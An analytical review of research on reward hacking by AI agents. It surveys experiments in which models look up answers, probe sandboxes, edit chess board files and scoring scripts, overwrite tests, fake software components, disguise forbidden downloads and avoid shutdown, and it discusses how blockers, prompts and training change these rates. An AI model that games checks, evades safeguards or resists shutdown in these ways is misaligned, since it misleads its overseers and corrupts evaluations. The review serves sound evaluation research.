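The agents always had web search and could look around their own sandbox. The researchers audited all 1,518 runs for cheating, including failed attempts. They then excluded one model's 23 runs under the standard prompt because that model had mostly stopped without doing anything.

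| | Baseline | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of runs with attempted cheating | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Runs with cheating by web search | 161 | 76 | 25 |
| Runs with cheating by probing the sandbox | 15 | 29 | 20 |
| Puzzles passed by cheating | 78 | 30 | 11 |
| Puzzles solved honestly | 132 | 174 | 174 |

Clearer rules may explain part of the first drop. Under the baseline prompt, nobody had told the models that looking up a solution was wrong, and the researchers had given them a search tool. A model that used it may have been trying to do what the user wanted. That explanation doesn't hold under the severe prompt, which stated the rule. In seven runs, the model mentioned the rule and then broke it.

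Claude Opus 4.8 solved 8 puzzles honestly and passed 11 by cheating under the baseline prompt, but solved 20 honestly under the standard prompt. It had apparently been looking up answers to puzzles it could solve. So agents sometimes hack even when they could do the work honestly, although they hack more when honest work gets harder.

Kouremetis and colleagues also conclude that the prompts may have redirected some cheating. Web search outnumbered sandbox probing by about 11 to 1 at first but by only 1.25 to 1 under the severe prompt, and seven models that had not probed before began to do so. But the ratio changed mostly because web search fell sharply. Probing rose only from 15 runs to 20, an increase that could easily be chance with one run per puzzle. Google's two models account for 12 of the 29 cases under the standard prompt, and without them the three counts are 13, 17 and 17.

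It is safer to conclude that the prompts greatly reduced web search but had little effect on probing. Agents may probe out of habit, because looking through the file system is a normal first step in a hacking puzzle. Kouremetis (2026) reported in a blog summary, also titled *Every Model Cheats*, that the prompts increased cheating in some models, but the full paper attributes those increases to ordinary variation between runs.

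### Closing a route during training

A model that is rewarded for exploiting an opening early in training can become more inclined to hack later. Closing the opening could therefore reduce that inclination as well as the opportunity to hack.

Removing the obvious openings did not end the hacking when the Qwen team at Alibaba trained a coding model, according to *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026). The team first removed the obvious links from each project to its later versions, which contained the fixes. As training continued, agents found new ways to retrieve the fixes, such as reconnecting the project to GitHub or downloading another copy.

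The team kept network access because honest agents need it to install packages and read documentation. It added a blocker that refuses any command containing both a link to a code repository and a tool for downloading from it, and shows the agent a message that the action is forbidden.

The report plots SWE-bench Verified scores over training with and without this blocker. Without it, the agent learned to retrieve known fixes as it became more capable, so the score was no longer a good measure of its skill. When the blocker was in place, the agent learned to work for longer, and the average turns per task grew from 50 to 130. The team inspected runs by hand and found that the hacking had effectively disappeared.

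This is good evidence that closing one route may not be enough and that a second attempt can work. It is weaker evidence about whether the model was still inclined to hack, because the report gives no count of the commands the blocker refused. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from Xiaomi, does track attempts, by counting the commands a Qwen model used to look up later versions while it trained in environments that still contained the fixes. Xiaomi then cleaned its own training environments and found no hacking, but it checked only its own model, so the result doesn't show how the Qwen model would have behaved after the cleaning.

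*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a later paper by the Qwen team, measures suspicious behaviour in environments that the team had already hardened. Agents searched the project's history in 21% of runs, but those runs succeeded less often than average (57% against 60%). Agents retrieved a copy of the solution in only 4% of runs, and 72% of those succeeded. The hardening seems to have stopped history searches from helping agents succeed, without making the searches rare. The comparison is only a correlation, though, and programmers often read a project's history for legitimate reasons.

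The team then filtered out flawed tasks and monitored the agents' behaviour during training. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks solved by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share solved honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The apparent score, which is the sum of the two shares, dropped from about 69% to 61%, even though honest performance had improved by half.

Dan and colleagues make a similar comparison for a finished model. With network access, the model copied solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed. With GitHub blocked, it still passed 237 of those 351. It therefore didn't need to copy from GitHub to pass about two-thirds of these tasks, though it may have remembered some of the solutions from training.

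Some of the 114 losses could be due to chance, because models don't solve the same tasks every time. But Dan and colleagues also cite a separate repair of the same benchmark, in which blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 of its failures into passes. Chance is unlikely to explain such a lopsided result.

The same project has the clearest examples of substitution. In the final version, agents could reach nothing on the network except the model itself. A few that could no longer download a software component made a fake one instead. Their solutions passed in the agents' own sandbox but failed when the researchers applied only the submitted code changes to a clean copy of the codebase. In another run, an agent tried and failed to disguise a forbidden download as permitted traffic. There were only a handful of such cases across 642 tasks and 11 systems.

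Rogero sees a broader pattern in which agents often escalate when a way to cheat is closed, with the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as the extreme case. The examples show that closing a route doesn't always stop an agent. But they mostly involve different models on different tests, so they don't establish how often the same agent would escalate.

### Attempts that no longer pay

A designer can close an opening without the agent noticing. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) did this in *RewardHackingAgents*, with agents that improve machine learning models. The agent's workspace contains the scoring script and the held-out test data, so the agent can cheat by changing the script or by training on the test data. The researchers compared four set-ups, with both routes open, only the script route closed, only the data route closed, or both closed.

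To test the closures, they first ran a scripted attacker that always tried both routes. It succeeded every time unless both were closed, which confirms that closing one route does not affect the other.

They then ran ordinary agents, built on two small language models and instructed only to improve the score. These agents never touched the test data, but they edited the scoring script in about half of the runs. Half of the runs were compromised when the score came from that script, and none were when it came from a protected copy elsewhere. The results show only that using the protected copy eliminated successful tampering, although the abstract describes it as eliminating the attempts. It also lengthened the typical run by 25% to 31%.

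The 50% figure is weak evidence about other models. Any edit to the scoring script counted as an attempt, even if the agent did not understand what it was doing, and one of the two language models has only about a billion parameters. The researchers also used equal numbers of two types of agent, so a rate of almost exactly half might mean that one type always edited the script and the other never did.

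In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the same gap with much more capable models. They ran 13 combinations of agent software and model five times on each of 20 programming projects, with time limits of 2 to 10 hours. Before accepting a project, they had another agent look for ways to cheat and fixed the ones it found. Hacking behaviour still appeared in 13.8% of the 1,300 runs, but no exploit earned a reward, so counting only successful hacks would give a rate of zero.

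Both numbers can be true because the three-factor formula counts only successful hacks, whereas the attempt rate depends on what the agent thinks it can reach. An agent may keep trying a closed route until it learns that the route is closed, then stop only because trying is futile. A falling attempt rate is therefore weak evidence that the agent has become less inclined to hack, and a falling success rate is even weaker evidence.

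| Comparison | What changed in the formula | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| *ImpossibleBench*, visible or hidden tests | Whether an opening is reachable | Whether agents would still cheat if they could see the tests |
| *ImpossibleBench*, strict or loose prompts | Whether agents use an opening they have found | Whether the same holds when honest work can succeed |
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, hardening | Whether openings are reachable and easy to find | Whether agents became less inclined to hack |
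| *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, harder tasks | Finding and using openings | How much each of the two contributed |
| Dreadnode's prompts | Finding and using openings | How much was better understanding of the rules |
| Qwen's blocker | Reachability at first, then probably use, through training | How often agents still tried |
| *RewardHackingAgents*, locked scoring script | Reachability, without the agents changing their behaviour | Whether more capable agents would notice the lock |

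The experiments that closed openings show that designers can prevent most successful hacks of the kinds they know about. But these experiments can't establish that the openings were the main cause of the hacking, because changing only the instructions sometimes had at least as large an effect, as it did for GPT-5 on the impossible puzzles.

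## Is a loophole planted on purpose a fair test?

Researchers can plant a loophole, rather than close one, and see whether a model uses it. In the three-factor formula, this sets the chance that a loophole is reachable to 1, so the hack rate depends only on the chances that the model finds it and then uses it. But a planted loophole is about as exposed as one can be, and a model may use it because doing so appears to be what the designers wanted. Critics have made this objection in most detail against Palisade's chess experiment.

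### A game the models could not win honestly

Palisade gave each model a command line on a computer set up for a game of chess. The prompt began "Your task is to win against a powerful chess engine", followed by the command for submitting moves and instructions to look around, start a game and play as Black. The opponent was Stockfish, a chess program that no language model of the time could beat. The board position was in an ordinary text file that the model could edit.

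The models could write down their thoughts between moves. According to the blog Schneier on Security, o1-preview wrote, when it was losing, that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then changed the position so that Stockfish resigned. The researchers thought calling the opponent "powerful" was enough to prompt this, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o1-preview model manipulates game files to force a win against Stockfish*.

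In the early results, o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of games and DeepSeek R1 in 11%. Most attempts failed. The technology site BGR reports that o1-preview won 7 of the 52 games in which it tried to cheat and lost all 71 of the others. Those counts give an attempt rate of 42%, so they probably don't cover exactly the same games. Palisade later measured attempt rates of 88% for o3 and 36% for o1-preview. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to cheat only when the researchers suggested it.

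Palisade Research's fundraising post *Help keep AI under human control* attributes the original result to "o1". That is misleading, because BGR lists the finished o1 among the models that never tried.

### The same game with other prompts

In a later replication, a different team added one sentence at a time to Palisade's prompt. A language model read the transcripts and counted a run as a hack if the player attempted one, whether or not it succeeded. The figures in brackets are for runs in which the player planned or hinted at a hack but did not attempt it.

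| Model | Palisade's result | Original prompt | "Please don't cheat" added | "Please win at all costs" added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 88% | 72% (10%) | 12% (24%) | 76% (22%) |
| o1-preview | 36% | 16% (22%) | 0% (0%) | 41% (39%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% (40%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | – | 0% | 0% | 0% (27%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% (0%) |

Of the three Claude models, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet ever hacked, and only when told to win at all costs. Giving Claude Opus 4 up to 100 steps instead of 20 made no difference. o3 still hacked in 25% of runs when asked not to modify the board and in 16% when asked not to manipulate the environment, so the specific ban worked slightly less well than the general one.

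Some of these hacks barely qualified as attempts. In one run that the judge counted, o3 said it would look for loopholes, but its last command only displayed the game's source code.

### The case against the chess study

Critics and defenders of the study, including Palisade staff, have argued about it at length online. The critics' argument goes roughly like this:

1. Hacking means getting access that nobody intended you to have, usually by defeating some protection, and using it to gain an unfair advantage.
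2. Palisade supplied the access. It left the files unprotected and told the models to look around.
3. The prompt did not present the game as a contest of chess skill, so a model could reasonably take it for a puzzle in lateral thinking.
4. When instructions are that unclear, an unwanted result shows a flaw in the instructions and not in whoever followed them.

One critic compares the models to landscapers told to clear up a mess of branches. The owner has reason to worry about them if they also demolish a white gazebo, but if they clear away an unlabelled sculpture made of branches, the owner gave bad instructions.

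The objection to the word "hacking" is fair as a complaint about publicity. Morris (2025), in *Sore loser*, told readers of *Fortune* that AI "often resorts to cheating in order to win", which most people would take as a judgment of character. But the objection has no bearing on whether this was reward hacking, which doesn't require bad intent. Defenders point out that nobody asked for proof of bad intent before calling the behavior of the boat that circled for points reward hacking.

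The critics are also right that Palisade gave the model access to the game's files. A defender replies that the prompt mentioned only the program for submitting moves, and that running the game on the model's own machine didn't mean offering it those files. This also seems right, because access doesn't imply permission. For example, a coding agent can usually edit the tests, but its users still don't want it to delete them.

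The dispute therefore depends mostly on whether the models had reason to think the edit was forbidden. A Palisade researcher argues that the models knew the rules of chess, which are well known. The critic answers, more convincingly, that the rules are the same in a tournament and in a puzzle that involves a chessboard, so knowing them doesn't tell a model which situation it is in. For example, a programmer who edits a position to check how Stockfish behaves when losing isn't cheating.

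The replication also supports the critic. Adding three words eliminated all of o1-preview's hacking and five-sixths of o3's. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, found similar sensitivity in another chess test, whose prompt asked agents to beat the best chess algorithms. Cheating fell sharply when they changed one sentence so that agents had to show their chess ability with other players.

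Palisade also tested whether models would avoid being shut down during a task. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), telling models to comply with shutdown requests reduced avoidance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3. Grok 4 still avoided shutdown 72% of the time, and its rate fell to 2% only when the prompt put shutdown above any other instruction.

These drops don't prove that the models had misunderstood. A model that knew the edit was unwelcome but made it anyway until someone objected would produce the same numbers. Unclear instructions also can't easily explain why o3 still hacked in 12% of runs after being asked not to cheat.

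The prompt also can't explain the differences between models, since o3 and the Claude models received the same one. They may, however, have differed in how they interpreted the task rather than in their willingness to cheat. Defenders say the result matters anyway, because many people will give agents a command line and a vague request. I think they are right, and that the claim that the instructions show nothing about the model is too strong. The original chess result shows that some models resolve a vague instruction in favour of winning, but not that they would break a rule they had understood. Palisade Research itself says that behavioural tests of this kind mostly produce existence proofs, which show that a model can do something under certain conditions but not when or why it will.

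### Chess from a winning position

CheatBench is designed to remove the excuse that the task was impossible or the rules unclear. In its chess and Go games, the agent starts from a favourable position against another language model. A configuration file shows that a game engine is available. Asking the engine for moves counts as cheating, but noticing the file does not.

Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in none of these games, GPT-6 Astra in 25%, GPT-6 Sol in 82% and Grok 4.7 in 100%. An agent that starts with an advantage has much less reason to think the designers want it to find a trick.

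Phan and colleagues mostly avoid explicitly banning cheating. They argue that an interviewer can expect a candidate's own work without listing every forbidden action, and that a ban would reveal to the agent what is being tested. Adding "Don't cheat!" or a request for the agent's own work often reduced cheating substantially, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when asked for its own work.

The objection that the agents misread what the situation implied is hard to defend in one case, where Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein for a manager assessing its abilities. After seven rejected designs, it wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's submission, then opened the file with its next command.

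### Text games with four planted hacks

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* presents Hack-Verifiable TextArena, a benchmark that adds a simulated file system to 21 text games, including Wordle, Sudoku and Battleship. The benchmark automatically flags each use of a planted hack.

The researchers tested 12 models. Each model played five sequences of three games in every environment, and a sequence counted as hacked if the model triggered the hack at least once.

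| Planted hack | What triggers it | Average hack rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden solution | Reading a file that contains the answer | 12.7% | 0–56.3% |
| Logical bug | Exploiting an error in the game's code | 34.8% | 8–50% |
| Opponent's instructions | Reading them | 17.5% | 0–60% |
| Opponent's messages | Writing into what the opponent sees | 3.8% | 0–31.4% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited bugs at the lowest rate but tampered with the opponent's messages at the highest, so a test with only one planted loophole can give a misleading picture of a model. The models could win without hacking, and on average they won about half of the games they played honestly.

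The rules about files are much less clear. The researchers deliberately left the prompts ambiguous because real instructions are ambiguous too. In Wordle, they tell the model that it can use the user's files without using up a turn, and they don't forbid it from reading any of them. The critics of the chess study could repeat nearly all of their argument here.

In an extra experiment with Wordle, Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5 read the answer file in every run when the prompt gave its location, but never when they had to find it themselves. They may have taken the directions as permission, or they may not have looked for the file without them.

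Bugs are better evidence when they let an agent break a stated rule of the game. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player must not put a larger disc on a smaller one, but the planted bug allows it. In one run, o3 wrote "I can cheat by making direct moves". In a separate experiment, explicitly forbidding hacks lowered the hack rate for all five models but did not eliminate it. Threatening to replace a model if it lost had little effect, and Claude and Gemini hacked less under that threat.

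### Sales quotas and customer ratings

In Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, many of the planted temptations involve no secret file. Their eight settings are:

- A customer service agent can avoid sending the rating link to angry customers.
- A data-entry agent can invent an answer for a task whose description is missing.
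- An email assistant can hide a message that recommends replacing it.
- A sales agent can reach its quota by recording an invalid sale.
- In two sets of programming puzzles, one easy and one hard, a model can write code that satisfies an incorrect test.
- In two multiple-choice tests, a model can pick a high-scoring answer that is wrong or harmful.

The customer service test compares how a model treats angry and friendly customers, so nobody has to judge any single conversation. The hack rate is the share of angry customers who don't get the link minus the share of friendly customers who don't, with negative results set to zero. If a model leaves out the link for 30% of angry customers and 5% of friendly ones, its hack rate is 25%.

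Setting negative results to zero inflates low rates a little. With 100 conversations of each kind, a model that treats both groups alike and forgets the link 10% of the time would have an average hack rate of about 1.7% by chance alone.

Every frontier model hacked in most of the settings, Grok 4 the most and the two Claude models the least. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of models from before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The later model in each pair hacked more, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. Since both models in a pair got the same prompts, bad instructions alone can't explain the increase. Part of the increase may reflect ability, because some earlier models struggled to get far enough in the complicated settings to hack at all.

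The researchers also told the data-entry agent to skip any task it couldn't solve, which reduced hacking to 7% for Grok and below 3% for every other model. In the sales setting, forbidding the specific exploit brought hacking close to zero. Both measures worked less well on the programming puzzles, where, as in *ImpossibleBench*, no honest solution can pass every test.

The researchers acknowledge that some of their settings may be ambiguous in ways they missed. They are somewhat reassured that, in most settings, at least one model rarely hacked, which suggests that models could work out the intended behaviour. The multiple-choice tests seem the weakest to me, because a model could easily take being told that the grader prefers a certain wrong answer as a request for that answer.

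### Grid worlds with a second score

The AI Safety Gridworlds, released in 2017, are small puzzles in which an agent moves around a grid. Some have an observed reward, which is the proxy, and a hidden score for the true objective. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapted the gridworlds into text for language models. The researchers did not describe the goal or the rewards to the models, partly so that the models wouldn't recognise the published puzzles.

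In the Boat Race puzzle, the agent earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, but the designers want it to complete laps. GPT-5-mini eventually got stuck stepping on and off one arrow. To check whether the missing instructions caused this, Çağatan and Zhao told one model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps.

| Model and prompt | Hidden score | Observed reward |
|---|---|---|
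| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, no goal given | −9.06 | −19.94 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told to complete laps | 21.96 | 6.82 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, no goal given | 48.42 | 24.07 |

They conclude that unclear instructions were not the main problem, since the Instruct model still did worse than a model with no instructions. I am not convinced, because stating the goal closed 54% of the gap in the hidden score. The Instruct model's observed reward was also negative at first, so it was failing at both the proxy and the true objective, which looks more like incompetence than reward hacking.

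A good hidden score can be just as misleading. In a puzzle that tests whether agents resist being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27, about the maximum. Its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the off switch for an object to collect.

The training experiments are more convincing. Before training, smaller Qwen models did badly on both the observed reward and the hidden score. After reinforcement learning on the observed reward, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models earned about 22 points of it in Boat Race by going back and forth, while their hidden score ended near zero. Completing laps would have earned more even on the observed reward, about 50 points, but the models converged on the exploit before they had tried a full lap.

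### What a planted loophole needs

A clear rule against using a planted loophole may lower the hack rate, but it makes each remaining hack much stronger evidence that the model would knowingly break a rule for a higher score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of models would do this, and that they use a certain loophole 90% of the time. If the rule is unclear, the other models might use it 60% of the time because they think it is allowed. A model that uses the loophole then has a 27% chance of being a rule-breaker, only slightly above the original 20%. If a clear rule cuts use to 50% among the rule-breakers and 3% among the rest, the chance rises to 81%.

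The task also needs to be solvable without the loophole. Otherwise, a model may treat the task as broken or the loophole as the intended solution, and the experimenters can't tell whether it would have solved the task honestly if it could.

A planted loophole should resemble one that agents have found in practice, such as a leftover answer file or a test that accepts bad code. The resemblance matters more for predicting what the model will do elsewhere than for deciding whether it broke a rule. The uneven results across the four hacks in TextArena suggest that such predictions are risky even between similar games.

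Finally, the environment should automatically record each use of the loophole, because a judge's false positives can outnumber the real hacks when hacking is rare. If a model hacks in 20 of 1,000 runs and a judge wrongly flags 3% of the honest ones, the judge adds about 29 false cases. The recorded event should also be specific enough to indicate hacking, since submitting an answer copied from a file is better evidence than opening the file.

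| Test | Honest route | Clear rule | Familiar opening | Automatic record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade's chess test | No | No | Yes, editable files | No |
| Hack-Verifiable TextArena | Yes | For some bugs, but not for files | Yes | Yes |
| Eight settings of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues | In some settings | In some settings | In some settings | Mostly |
| Text gridworlds | Yes | No | No, toy puzzles | Yes |
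| CheatBench's board games | Yes | Implied | Yes, a leaked configuration | Partly |

None of these tests fully meets all four conditions, and the conditions can conflict. An explicit ban makes the rule clear, but it may help a model recognise that it is being tested, and ordinary users rarely include one. Running the same test with and without the ban avoids this choice. The version with the ban measures how often a model breaks a stated rule, and the difference between the two versions shows how much stating the rule changes the model's behaviour. In the chess replication, o3's rate was 12% with the ban, 60 percentage points lower than without it.

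## Does hacking learned in one environment carry over to others?

Suppose a coding agent learns during training to copy the finished repair from a certain build folder. On a different project, it might still look in that folder, be more skilled at finding exploits in general, or be more ready to use the ones it finds. Looking in that folder helps only if the new project has the same opening. In the three-factor formula for the hack rate, skill affects the chance that the agent finds an opening, and readiness affects the chance that it uses an opening it has found.

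One carelessly built training environment could make a model more likely to hack in environments that other people built with care, if the model's readiness to hack carries over. If only the specific exploit carries over, the harm is limited to the environment where designers left it exposed, and they can solve the problem by closing it there.

### Robots that needed a flawed simulator

Evolutionary robotics has clear cases of exploits that failed to transfer. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey evolved small neural networks in simulation and then ran them on a real Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot. One task was to drive around an arena without hitting anything, and the other was to approach a lamp. The simulated sensors and motors had either no random error (noise), the amount measured on the real robot, or double that amount. The researchers did five evolutionary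 runs for each combination of task and noise level.

The obstacle task rewarded driving fast and straight. In the noiseless simulator, one network scored well by always turning exactly 90 degrees, which took it round the room indefinitely. The real robot never turned exactly 90 degrees. If each turn is off by a random 2 degrees, for example, the heading is typically off by about 20 degrees after 100 turns, because the total of independent errors grows with the square root of their number. The robot couldn't settle into the route, and because the network was blind on one side, the robot ran into things.

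Noise in the simulator makes a trick like this score badly, but too much noise creates new tricks. One light-seeking network that evolved under double noise steered with two sensors, whose signals were both too weak to drive the robot forward when it faced the lamp directly. In the simulator, random jumps in the readings regularly pushed both signals high enough to move it forward. The real sensors were less noisy, so the robot jittered from side to side and hardly got closer.

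The researchers also scored, out of 10, how closely each real robot's behaviour matched the simulation. The averages were:

| Noise in the simulator | Obstacle avoidance | Light seeking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured on the robot | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

These scores are subjective, and each average comes from only five runs. Jakobi and colleagues also caution that the Khepera is much easier to simulate than most robots. The two failures are better evidence than the averages, because the researchers worked out why each network needed the wrong amount of noise.

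The evolved networks could only drive in one fixed way, so when the 90-degree trick stopped working, they couldn't find another. The same is true of Sims's twitching swimmers. These cases show that an exploit can fail to carry over from the simulator where it evolved, but they aren't evidence about whether skill at finding exploits or readiness to use them carries over.

### Exploits that work in many places

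Software exploits can carry over to more environments, because many projects use the same tools. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on programming problems graded by pytest, a common program for running tests. Known tricks can make pytest report a pass when the code is wrong, and they work on any problem. The researchers also ran each program through a stricter grader that these tricks can't fool, and they counted a submission as a hack only if it contained a trick, passed pytest and failed the stricter grader.

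Hu and colleagues then took programs from two of the trained models and showed them to models that had not had this training, presenting them as a teammate's work on other problems. After seeing ten programs from one of the trained models, Claude Opus 4.7 produced a confirmed hack in 85% of its own submissions, so example code alone was enough to spread the exploit. GPT-5.5 did so in 0.4%. GPT-5.5 is a strong programmer, so its low rate probably doesn't reflect a lack of ability. The researchers conclude that a model adopts a hack only if it is both able and willing to.

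In some cases, models may have copied a trick without intending to cheat. The trick that spread most was in a configuration file that looks like ordinary test setup, and a model could have included it to match its teammate's style. A trick that ended the program early spread much less.

The deflationary view leads to a good remedy for exploits like these, because fixing a flaw in a tool that many environments share removes the exploit from all of them.

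### One loophole, switched on and off

To see how an exposed loophole affects a model, one team trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with and without one on medium and hard problems from the programming site LeetCode. A function called run_tests checked each answer. The model's code could overwrite the real tests by defining its own run_tests, but only when the loophole was on. The prompt gave the function's name but did not mention that the model could replace it.

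Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. When trained with the loophole on, it learned to hack in every run, after about 80 to 100 steps. On new problems, these trained models hacked 79% of the time, and in another 14% of cases they solved the problem correctly but still overwrote the tests. Models trained with the loophole off hacked about 0% of the time, even when tested with it on. The tests used ten different function names, so the models that learned to hack had not just memorized one name.

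Reinforcement of rare hacks helps explain the jump from 0.09% to 79%. If each training step covered 256 answers, the untrained model would have tried the hack about once every four steps. On a problem the model otherwise fails, a successful hack earns more reward than any honest attempt, so training makes the hack more common. The next step then has more hacks to reinforce.

This is strong evidence for part of the deflationary view, since the model never learned the hack without the loophole. But the loophole alone did not determine whether models hacked. In another set of runs, the researchers left it in and penalized every answer that a perfectly accurate detector flagged as a hack. Those models hacked about 0% of the time and solved slightly more problems than models trained without the loophole. When the researchers discarded the flagged answers instead of penalizing them, attempts to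 overwrite the tests kept increasing, although successful hacks reached only 0.9%.

The experiment tested transfer only to new problems and new function names. The loophole was the same kind each time, so the results don't show whether the models would have exploited a different kind.

### Able to hack and ready to hack

In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, fine-tuned models on examples of 13 types, and tested them on the other 13. The problem descriptions contained clues from which a model could in principle work out the exploit.

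When prompted to find hacks, two open models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, each found about 35% of the new exploits. Without that prompt, GPT-OSS still used about 25%, but Qwen used less than 5%. If each model noticed the same exploits in both cases, then without the prompt GPT-OSS used about 70% of those it noticed, and Qwen less than 15%. The models may differ less in their willingness to hack than these figures suggest, because Qwen may not have looked for exploits when it wasn't prompted to.

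The same training therefore gave two models similar skill at hacking but very different readiness to do it. The gain in skill was also limited, since with a few exceptions fine-tuning made the models more reliable with exploits they could already find when asked. EleutherAI also tried to produce hacking through reinforcement learning on Qwen models, but the models learned it very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks.

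In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested a language model's skill at finding loopholes by closing each one once the model had used it. They took 32 sets of real regulations with known loopholes, such as a US rule on insider trading, and removed the amendments that had later closed those loopholes. The model proposed strategies, and a simulator scored the outcomes. After each successful exploit, the researchers added a rule against it and gave no reward to any strategy that broke the rule, so the model had to keep finding new exploits.

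Reinforcement learning rediscovered 61% of the historical loopholes, although the instructions never mentioned loopholes. The best method without training, which sampled the same number of strategies in one go, found 54%. The original model may have read about some of these loopholes, but both methods started from that model, so this can't easily explain the difference. The advantage is modest, and each search stayed within one set of rules, so the result is limited evidence of a skill that carries over to new environments.

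*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence for readiness. Its task is an arithmetic puzzle in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model can change both the file for its solution and the file with the code that checks it. Because the puzzle is simple, the researchers could calculate exactly whether each rewarded answer was correct.

Only two of eight models learned to hack when they went straight into reinforcement learning. The researchers then had other models first imitate about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the checks, including the about 1.2% in which o4-mini had cheated without being prompted to. After this training, several models that had not hacked before learned to do so within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Two of them ended up hacking in over 96% of cases, but Llama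 3.1 8B still rarely hacked.

Khalifa and colleagues then tested three of the models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, where the models could see up to three test cases. The figures are shares of the solutions that passed those visible tests.

| Model | Hacking before any of this training | Hacking afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% | 38% |

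The third model, Qwen3-8B, hacked in 3% of cases after imitating o4-mini and in 17% after reinforcement learning. On the puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked mostly by overriding the checking code. On HumanEval, the models instead copied expected answers from the visible tests into their programs. Because the models still cheated but used a different method, the researchers conclude that a disposition to cheat had transferred rather than a specific technique.

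In a variant of the experiment that penalised hacking during training on the puzzles, larger penalties also reduced hacking on HumanEval, from 38% to 15% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, still well above the original 3%. This is some evidence against the possibility that any training on these puzzles made the models worse programmers who fall back on copying. A language model identified the hacks on HumanEval, and its agreement with human reviewers ranged from moderate to substantial.

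The result hardest to reconcile with the deflationary view came when the researchers removed o4-mini's cheating solutions before the imitation stage. The same model could still edit the checking file throughout reinforcement learning, but its hacking stayed near zero, and it solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly. Since the exploit was equally available in both cases, the difference came from a small number of cheating examples that nobody had written on purpose.

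### From trivial tasks to harmful ones

A readiness to hack would be more worrying if it also extended to hacks that hurt someone. Taylor and colleagues (2025) studied this in *School of Reward Hacks* by training models on invented conversations in which an assistant games harmless tasks. Many of these tasks had nothing to do with computers, according to Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. The trained models also hacked unfamiliar tasks, including more realistic ones and ones where the hack was more serious. Some of the models began to misbehave in ways unrelated to scores.

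Another team tested more directly whether hacking carries over from cases of minor harm to cases of serious harm. The team used a language model to write 8,993 scenarios, each with its own list of commands, a description of how the reward worked, and a statement forbidding the possible hack. In one, a drone earned a point for each fire it detected and could earn more by starting fires. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on about 750 scenarios in which hacking did little harm, using example answers that earned the most reward. They then tested it on scenarios in which hacking required causing serious harm and avoiding getting caught.

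Successful hacking rose from 28% before fine-tuning to 78% after. When no training scenarios included oversight, the rate still rose from 23% to 50%, although evading oversight was new to the model. In that second test, the rate rose very little for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini.

The commands differed between scenarios, so a copied exploit can't explain these increases, and neither can an unclear rule. But the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with the original GPT-4.1 rather than with a copy fine-tuned on honest answers, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from readiness to hack and how much from practice at this kind of puzzle. All the scenarios also came from one process and shared a format that spelled out how to earn reward. Human reviewers found that 22 of the 25 hackable scenarios they checked worked as intended, so faulty scenarios are unlikely to explain a 50-point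 rise.

*Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* (2024) reports that training GPT-3.5 Turbo on four datasets that rewarded hacks such as flattery led to 2.6 times as much hacking on four others. Denison and colleagues (2024), at Anthropic, trained models on a series of tasks that could be gamed, first in simple ways and then in more sophisticated ones. In a few attempts at the final task, the models edited the code that calculated their own reward.

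That result drew a lot of attention and some well-founded criticism. The models changed their reward in only 7 of 32,768 attempts, all in one test environment. One critic read the cases and judged that perhaps a quarter to a half showed bad intent, which would put malicious successes at about 0.005% to 0.01% of attempts. Denison and colleagues presented the study as proof that such generalisation is possible, and said their training greatly exaggerated the incentives to hack.

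Defenders replied that a low rate matters if training later rewards the behaviour. At 7 in 32,768, a training run with a million attempts would contain about 214 successes to learn from. The experiment with the overwritten tests has since supported this reply by showing how training can turn a rare hack into the usual answer. The reply applies only if developers let a model reach its reward code during training, which even one of the defenders considered unlikely.

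*Honesty to Subterfuge*, a later study, found that GPT-4o, o1-preview and two smaller models could game similar tasks without any such training, after repeatedly reflecting on their attempts within one context. This makes it harder to attribute the hacking to the training, since some of the tendency was evidently there already. There is now better evidence than Denison and colleagues' seven cases that hacking generalises.

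### Did the researchers teach the models to hack?

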